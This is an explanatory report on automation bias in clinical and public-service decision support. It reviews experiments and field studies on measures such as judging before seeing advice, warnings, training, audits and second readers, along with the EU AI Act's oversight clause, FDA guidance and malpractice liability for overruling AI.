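One simple measure is to hide the software's advice until the nurse has recorded her own judgement. She then can't use the advice in place of her own examination, and it can't influence her first estimate. In theory, this should work better than descriptive flags, which people partly ignored, or explanations, which left much of the harm of biased advice in place. In experiments, hiding the advice has improved first judgements more than final decisions.

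### Deciding before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with 150 lay people in Spain, who each judged three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system rated it as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their own judgement and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The others did the same in reverse order. The table shows how many were right in the third case.

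| | Own judgement first (74 people) | AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 66% (before seeing the AI's rating) | 37% (after seeing it) |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were right far more often than those who had. But after the judgement-first group saw it, their number of right answers fell from 49 to 32, so at least 17 of the 49 people who had been right (35%) gave up a correct judgement. That share is similar to the harmful-switch rates of the lay people who used Ada and ChatGPT, even though these participants had just committed to an answer. With the rating on the screen, the two groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.26), although the sample was small enough to miss a benefit of 20 points.

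Only ten people in the judgement-first group finally agreed with the AI, which means 32 settled on "medium". Agudo and colleagues count that answer as wrong. Choosing it looks like anchoring, but it could also be a sensible compromise by someone who thinks the system may have information the witnesses lack.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, all with clear-cut witness statements. The AI was wrong in three cases. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who judged first and 28 among those who had already seen the AI's rating. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first again disappeared once everyone had seen the advice. In the judgement-first group, 31% then gave the right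 answer in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 30% in the AI-first group. Someone who was right 68% of the time would get all three right in only about 31% of attempts.

Green and Chen had a better result in an experiment that Agudo and colleagues summarise. Participants estimated the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could revise it afterwards. The evidence on final decisions is therefore mixed, even within the same field.

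Agudo and colleagues' results also leave open whether deciding first makes people reject good advice. In the first experiment, 63% of the AI-first group correctly judged both cases in which the advice was right, compared with 35% of the judgement-first group, who had not yet seen the advice. The gap shows how much good advice can help, but it doesn't measure how much of that help people lose by deciding first. The gap was not significant in the second experiment.

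*Who Goes First?* (2022) studies radiologists who read images with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but it reduced the benefit of correct advice. Deciding first seems to have made these radiologists more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

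They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. In triage, this could hide a consistent error, because fewer people would hear about each disagreement.

Whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first seems to matter less when clinicians compare their reasoning with the AI's in detail. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case independently. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using their usual resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI alone scored 90%, so moving toward its answer was usually right, and these averages are weak evidence of how clinicians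 did when it was wrong.

### Interfaces that force people to think

Asking for a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forms in an online experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own choice first, some had to ask for the AI's advice and some had to wait for it. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with a similar one that contained less.

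Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. Agudo and colleagues reported that when the AI was wrong, people who decided before seeing its answer did better than people who saw it first, although no group avoided automation bias completely.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that reduced over-reliance the most. A hospital that tried several designs and kept the one its nurses preferred could therefore end up with the least protective one. Nurses may also work around a step they dislike. If a screen requires a provisional triage level before it shows the software's recommendation, a nurse in a hurry can enter level III for every patient and wait for the recommendation.

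Participants with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort, gained more from cognitive forcing than the others did. If the same is true in triage, cognitive forcing would help least with the staff who are most inclined to accept advice unchecked, and a patient's protection would depend on who was on duty.

A forced pause gives a nurse time to look at the patient again. She may notice that the software rated his urgency too low, but the pause doesn't show her how it rated last week's patients. Pauses can expose a consistent bias only if someone collects the cases in which nurses disagreed with the software.

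### Warning people about errors

Warnings cost almost nothing to add. Vicente and Matute, who had shown that people can inherit a system's bias, tested warnings with the same tissue-sample task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. As before, the AI gave wrong advice only for samples with one particular mixture of cells, and participants classified further samples after the researchers switched the AI off.

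In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and others nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment (198 people recruited online) and the third (243 people) used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group that worked without the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

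| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants did significantly better than unwarned ones in the first two experiments, but not in the third. The results are more consistent than this suggests. Roughly combining them, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a benefit of about 11 percentage points while the AI was on (95% confidence interval 5 to 17). But in the third experiment, even warned participants misclassified these samples eight times as often as people who had never had the AI.

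Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. Their data only weakly support this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" framings was not significant. They also conclude from the third experiment that warnings protect people from inheriting the bias. With the AI off, warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never had its advice, but neither did they differ significantly from unwarned participants.

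In the first experiment, warnings did not increase errors on samples where the AI was right. This is weak evidence that warnings have no side effects, because most of those samples were so easy that people hardly needed good advice. Warnings could cause more errors if they made nurses more suspicious of correct advice about difficult patients.

Knowing how often a system errs evidently doesn't tell people when to overrule it, even when its bias is consistent. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned participants and 81% of the unwarned ones reported noticing errors in the AI's advice. Both groups put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations, even though all the errors concerned one visible type of sample.

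The researchers had also expected people to resist advice that missed a disease more than advice that wrongly indicated one, since a missed disease seems more dangerous. Neither the second nor the third experiment showed a significant difference between the two. The participants had no medical training and were not assessing real patients, but the result gives hospitals no reason to assume that staff will be especially alert to under-triage.

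A warning that names the affected group could be more useful than a general one. A nurse who knows that a tool rates patients with kidney disease too low can correct for it, at least roughly. But someone has to discover the bias first. Even with a warning and a visible score for gender, the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory system as much as a fair one.

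### Training with planted failures

Training can let people experience a system's errors instead of reading about them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments with simulated industrial processes in which participants who saw the supporting system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight experiment, explaining automation bias to people and encouraging them to check worked better than only prompting them to check.

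Relying less on a system's advice is an improvement only if the advice people reject is wrong. Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression of a system reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies but can also make people too reluctant to use it. A training course that showed nurses more failures than the real software produces could make them too reluctant to use the software.

Training doctors to use AI has not eliminated over-reliance, since flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Everyone in that trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Medical schools have begun to teach the use of AI earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what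 AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot.

Because a single lesson may fade, Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in working software and pointing them out when people miss them. In triage, this would need a safeguard that corrects every planted error before it affects a patient. Nurses would learn where to look if the errors were concentrated among, say, patients who speak little of the local language, but from randomly scattered errors they would learn only that the software sometimes fails. Like a specific warning, this targeted training can cover only patterns that the hospital already knows about.

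### Showing doctors which answers to doubt

Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

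Across all six cases, doctors with the extra information scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the prompts made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases would be about 15 points. It would be larger if amber or red lights had led doctors to reject some sound advice.

The researchers call the traffic light a behavioural nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, but it also gave doctors a second opinion on each answer. It showed them which advice to doubt, which general warnings fail to do. The trial may have favoured the traffic light, because the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately and the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes.

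A bias that several models share would be harder to expose. If three models each missed one error in five, independently of one another, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time. But models trained on records that understate how ill a group is could all miss the same error, and the light would be green. Four systems that appear to agree would then give the doctor a more persuasive reason to accept a wrong answer than one system would.

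### Responsibility for the decision

Staff may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability affects how much effort people put into checking, which they may otherwise leave to the machine as they would to a co-worker.

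Kupfer and colleagues tried this in personnel selection, along with a warning and a change in the display. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two invented jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and participants could open further pages about each one. For each job, the ratings were too high for two applicants and too low for one, whose academic title the system had not recognised. Participants could see these errors only if they went past the first page to the next level of detail.

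One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
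| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Participants in the third group felt more responsible than the others, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The instruction may have added little because everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation. Earlier research suggests that responsibility improves performance when people have to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they answer only for the result.

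A triage nurse who is held accountable only for bad outcomes can protect herself by rating everyone as urgent, or by following the software and blaming it afterwards. Asking her to explain a sample of her decisions, including some in which she agreed with the software, would give her a reason to check its advice without pushing her to accept or reject it.

The warning made people check more, but it did not significantly improve their choices. On the second job, the significant increase in checking was on pages recording applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the dashboard's errors could not be found. A general instruction to check everything doesn't direct people to where checking would help. Warned participants still rated their own decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5).

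People who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may only be because careful people do both. The tasks were also too easy to show much improvement, since every group chose more than four suitable applicants out of five on average.

Changing the display had no clear benefit either. Participants who saw a single matching score for each applicant chose about as well as those who saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Kupfer and colleagues still advise designers to avoid single scores, but their results on decision quality do not support this advice.

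The failure to recognise an academic title is a small example of consistent bias, because it would lower the rating of everyone who held that title. A participant who checked thoroughly could correct the error for one applicant at a time, but she would have had to connect errors from two separate tasks to suspect the rule behind them.

### Withholding advice when the system is unsure

A hospital can try to withhold bad advice instead of asking staff to resist it. The software might display a triage level only when its confidence exceeds some threshold and otherwise leave the nurse to decide alone. In those cases, no suggested level can sway the nurse's judgment or tempt the nurse to skip looking for relevant information, but some good advice is also lost.

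The invented example of nurses sorting 1,000 patients shows where the threshold should be. Right advice raised those nurses' accuracy from 80% to 92%, and wrong advice lowered it from 70% to 42%. If the advice is right for a share *p* of some group of patients, accuracy without and with advice is

without advice: 0.80*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*)

with advice: 0.92*p* + 0.42(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.7, so advice helps these nurses if it is right more than 70% of the time, and they would do better without it if it is right less often. Nurses who were better at recognising errors could benefit from less accurate advice.

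Like a confidence display, a threshold fails when the system reports high confidence in wrong advice about a group. In the example, the software was right for only half of the patients who spoke little of the nurses' language. It should have withheld its advice on them, but it would still give that advice if it reported high confidence. Staff may even trust the remaining errors more because they no longer see the low-confidence advice.

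Staff also need to see when the software has withheld its advice. A silent sepsis alarm already suggests that the patient is safe. If the alarm also stays silent when a prediction is too uncertain, nurses will be reassured in the cases where the predictions are least certain. A visible message that no assessment is available would avoid this.

### Adding a second reader

A second person can catch errors that the first one misses, but only if the two make different mistakes. In Skitka's flight experiments, two people who watched the same screen with the same aid did no better than one.

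Suppose two nurses in the invented example assess the same patient. When the advice is wrong, a nurse who sees it is wrong 58% of the time, and one who doesn't see it is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, both nurses would be wrong in about 34% of these cases if they both saw the advice, compared with about 17% if only one did. Both figures are probably too low because some patients are hard for everyone to assess, but hiding the advice from the second nurse should still help.

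Agudo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which a person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion to catch human mistakes, and an outside reviewer or committee resolves disagreements. They did not test this, and the reviewer would need a way to judge cases without simply favouring the more confident side. If the person and the AI made the same mistake, the case would not reach the reviewer.

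Having a second person assess every patient would roughly double the staff time needed for triage, which the software was supposed to reduce. A department could instead send a random tenth of its patients to a second nurse who doesn't see the advice. That would protect few patients directly, but it would provide a steady sample of judgements that the software had not influenced.

Choosing the patients at random is important. If second readers saw only patients whom the software rated as uncertain or the first nurse found puzzling, they would rarely see a low rating that was plausible but wrong. They might then catch most errors in difficult cases but miss nearly all the consistent errors.

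### Auditing recommendations by patient group

An audit can check for bias directly by comparing the advice, and the decisions staff make with it, across groups such as patients of different ages, sexes or languages. One nurse would need 23 shifts to see enough patients to detect a 15-point gap in accuracy, but a department with 200 arrivals a day sees that many in less than four days. Detecting a five-point gap would take about three weeks if the department learned the right answer for every patient.

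An audit also works better when no one knows which group to suspect. An analyst can check 20 characteristics and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5% by requiring stronger evidence for each one. With the usual correction for multiple comparisons, this takes about 1.9 times as many patients as a single comparison. A hospital can collect data on that many patients in days or weeks, but a nurse who relies on memory has no practical way to do so.

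It is harder to determine which recommendations were right, since the cost-predicting software would have passed an audit against actual costs. Judging triage recommendations by the treatment patients later received is equally risky, because a patient whom the software ranked too low may have received less treatment as a result. Senior nurses could re-rate a sample of records without seeing the software's triage level or the original decision, but records written after a hurried assessment may leave out an important sign.

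Asking staff for a judgement before they see the advice may do little to stop them from changing their minds, but it also records what they thought before the software influenced them. In the invented example, the nurses' first judgements contradict the advice for 45% of the patients who speak little of the nurses' language and for 23% of the others. An analyst could detect that gap with about 42 patients from the smaller group and 380 others, without knowing any patient's outcome.

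If nurses disagree with the software more often about one group of patients, the department knows which records to review first, and the direction of the disagreements shows whether the software's ratings tend to be lower or higher than the nurses'. The disagreements don't show who is wrong. The software may be biased, but the nurses may also find these patients harder to assess, or share a prejudice that the software lacks. The department should start counting disagreements early, because nurses who gradually adopt the software's errors will disagree with it less. Second readers who work without the advice can slow this process, but only if they don't use the same software on their other shifts.

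Once an audit has found a fault, the hospital can act for all the affected patients instead of relying on each nurse to notice it. In the example, switching off the advice for patients who speak little of the nurses' language would bring triage accuracy for those patients back from 67% to 75% without affecting anyone else. Retraining the software to predict a more suitable outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the manufacturer, could let these patients benefit from the advice too.

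Audits take money and time, and patients come to harm while the evidence accumulates. A department that doesn't record which patients need an interpreter can't compare them with its other patients, however many it treats. Small groups take the longest to audit, and a rural hospital might wait years to collect enough cases from one of them unless it pools its records with other hospitals that use the same software.

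## Human review in working services and under the law

Until an audit finds a fault in the software, patients depend on staff to catch its errors. Most of the evidence on how well staff do this comes from experiments in which no patient could be harmed. Researchers can't ethically feed bad advice to a working service, but a technical fault once did so at a child-welfare hotline.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

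De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. This is a form of triage, because the county can investigate only about 45% of reports. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that used public records to predict whether a child would later be removed from home or reported again, and showed workers a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

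For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so workers saw some incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers used the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, up from 58% before the tool arrived. But they investigated only 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk was understated and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose risk was understated and 15%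 of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

The wrong label may have caused some needless investigations, but in far fewer than 57% of those cases. Workers already investigated 58% of the riskiest cases before they had the tool, and the wrongly labelled ones were probably somewhat less risky.

When the correct score made investigation mandatory, workers investigated about as often whether the displayed score was high or low. If displayed scores had caused the rise from 58% to 71%, cases with a low displayed score should have been investigated less often. Either there were too few of these cases to detect a difference, or something else contributed to the rise.

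De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success largely to information that the faulty calculation lacked. Workers had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. The tool's scores came without explanations, and the researchers are unsure whether explanations would have helped. Workers might have spotted the fault from a list of the data used, or they might have decided from it that they didn't need to open the records.

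Workers corrected many effects of a recurring fault case by case, apparently without discovering the fault itself. Similarly, the doctors in Hudes's report rejected harmful advice without suspecting manipulation. The workers' success depended on the kind of fault. In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the tool should have displayed. If the tool had learned to overstate the risk in poor families, its "correct" scores would contain that bias, and a worker who followed them would count as right. The records could not have exposed such a bias as easily as they exposed a missing history.

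The tool did not clearly change the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children. Workers also showed no sign of following the mandatory label less often for children from wealthier neighbourhoods.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts that dispatchers ignored

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen underused good advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Most of the dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics.

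Between September 2018 and December 2019, the trial randomly showed or hid the software's alerts. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software gave dispatchers no explanation for its predictions. The table covers the calls in which the software suspected an arrest and a national registry later confirmed one.

| | Alert displayed | Alert hidden |
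|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. They recognised the others an average of about 20 seconds after the alert, roughly when they would have without it.

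The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +7 percentage points for the difference in recognition. The researchers had planned for a gain of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points.

Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts were false. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%, which a service might consider acceptable. But a dispatcher handles one call at a time and knows mainly that most alerts are false.

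The trial provides little evidence about commission errors, because Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from the main comparison. About 65% of the calls with false alerts received the full response, but that figure combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether seeing a false alert led dispatchers to send unneeded help.

Unlike many participants in the experiments, the hotline workers and dispatchers did not follow the software blindly. Both groups could use the call to form their own judgment. But neither study tested advice that was consistently worse for one group of patients. Software that analyses speech could plausibly do worse with some accents, for example, but the trial's main results do not compare callers by language.

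### What studies of working triage systems leave out

Abualruz and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of AI-supported triage, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. Nineteen used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three used written cases or interviews to study primary care, and none of the 22 used data from real patients in routine general practice. Meanwhile, online consultation requests to general practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, though not all the systems that handle them use AI.

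Reported accuracy is often high. Alamoudi and colleagues give typical values of 0.82 to 0.94 for the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. But few studies break accuracy down by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation, and almost none examine combinations such as age and ethnicity. Studies also rarely report how often the software misses urgent patients in each group. A review of emergency-department studies found the same gap.

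Studies that apply software to old records or written cases also can't show how often nurses would overrule it at work. A trial in a real department could, but it would need to report, for each group of patients, both how often nurses overruled the advice and how often they were right to do so, because override rates alone can mislead. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, nurses reject the advice for 25% of those who speak little of the nurses' language and 10% of the others. A hospital might take the higher rate as proof that nurses are protecting the patients who speak little of their language, although the advice still makes the nurses' decisions about those patients less accurate.

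Some patients may be missing from the data. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review that found that younger, richer and better-educated people use online consultations more often. A study of people who complete an online form could miss many of those whose symptoms the software would handle worst.

Alamoudi and colleagues call for trials in general practice and for continued monitoring after the software is installed, including monitoring for delayed diagnoses and harm to patients. Most current studies measure how well the software agrees with clinicians or with a reference standard. Agreement with clinicians is a weak test of safety if those clinicians make the same errors as the software or have already picked them up from it.

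### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many of these systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively. Developers must also enable overseers to understand the system's limitations and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

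Awareness alone may not be enough, because people who had been warned still followed biased advice in experiments by Vicente and Matute and by the Joint Research Centre. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty concerning overseers' awareness.

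The clause on automation bias doesn't mention under-reliance either. The Copenhagen dispatchers showed almost no inclination to follow the software automatically, and they missed 22 cardiac arrests that it had found.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by existing product-safety law, which includes medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use, which suggests the 2027 deadline applies, but triage software that is also a medical device may have until 2028.

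### Time-critical software in the United States

American regulators give more weight to whether a clinician has time to check the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software for clinicians avoids that status only if it meets all four legal criteria. The last is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

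The FDA (2026) interprets the fourth criterion in light of automation bias, which it argues increases in urgent situations because people don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion and remains a device. Examples include a sepsis alarm and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain if a clinician reviews the recommendation, but it does intend to regulate similar software for back pain caused by an injury.

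The evidence that urgency increases automation bias is weaker than the FDA suggests, and the only source the agency cites on the subject is a conference paper from 2004. The rule still makes sense, because a nurse who has no time to examine the basis for a recommendation can't review it independently, whether or not time pressure makes her more trusting.

It is less clear which triage decisions count as time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA kept the same overall approach as in its 2022 guidance and left this question from that guidance open. Assigning a level to a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department would almost certainly count, but choosing between a routine appointment this week and one next week might not.

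When software does not count as a medical device, review by clinicians largely replaces review by the FDA. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product can qualify even if few clinicians check its advice. The FDA recommends that developers describe the patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Such a description would be more useful to a nurse than a general warning about automation bias, but she would have to remember it when one of those patients arrived.

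### Blame for disagreeing with the software

Staff deciding whether to overrule software also have to consider how a court would judge that decision if they were wrong. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who do so may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The research, by Bernstein and colleagues, was published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The table shows how the verdicts changed with what participants read about the AI.

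| What the AI did | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates, perhaps because they had assumed it was almost always right.

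If real juries behaved like this, a radiologist who wrongly dismissed the AI's finding would be about 1.3 times as likely to lose in court as one who had no AI. If patients sued equally often in both situations, she would have to lower the highest probability of illness at which she would dismiss a finding by about a quarter to keep her legal risk the same. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. In a service like Copenhagen's, fear of being sued could lead dispatchers to obey every alert.

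The effect on triage would depend on the direction of the advice. A nurse who changes the software's level II to level III takes the same kind of risk as the radiologist who dismissed the AI's finding. A nurse who accepts a level IV that is not urgent enough is more like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleeding, and participants judged him no more harshly than one who had no AI. Fear of a lawsuit would make staff reluctant to make a rating less urgent, but would give them no new reason to question one that leaves a sick patient waiting. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge a doctor who relied too much on the AI by accepting a false alarm and giving harmful treatment.

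The team later tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about another invented lawsuit. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after two reviews, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. A second review might catch some errors in practice. But recording a judgement before seeing the advice did little to improve final decisions in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, so a similar routine could protect doctors in court more than it protects patients.

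These studies used written cases, but a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses its verdict. Bettelheim also notes that few legal precedents exist, so doctors may be reacting to a risk that nobody can yet measure.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called in November 2026 for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would make following the software even safer for doctors if it covered those who followed wrong advice but not those who mistakenly overruled correct advice. The association also wants developers to disclose their products' limitations and performance, which would give clinicians and jurors a better basis for judging an override.

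### Whether to rely on human review

The hotline is the best argument for keeping a person in charge. If the county had investigated every case with a mandatory label, it would have investigated all of the wrongly labelled cases instead of 57% of them. The workers also found families whose risk the tool had understated, which no rule based on the displayed score could have done. Such faults are common in working software and can affect patients long before anyone measures them.

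However, a human reviewer can make a poor system look safer than it is. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, who says too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. A hospital that expects its nurses to catch errors may accept software it would otherwise reject, or delay an audit.

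Responsibility may then fall on the person least able to fix the fault. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that install it or the regulators. The researchers argue that people do this because the doctor appears to be in control. A nurse can correct one patient's rating, but only the developer can retrain the software, and the hospital decides how many patients the nurse must assess in an hour.

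The hotline's advantages may not last either. Its workers had learned to judge reports without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A hospital could have new nurses practice without the software, but a missing source of information is harder to replace. In online triage, the software collects the patient's answers and suggests an urgency level. A clinician who approves that level after reading only the answers has not heard the patient's voice and has little information that the software lacked.
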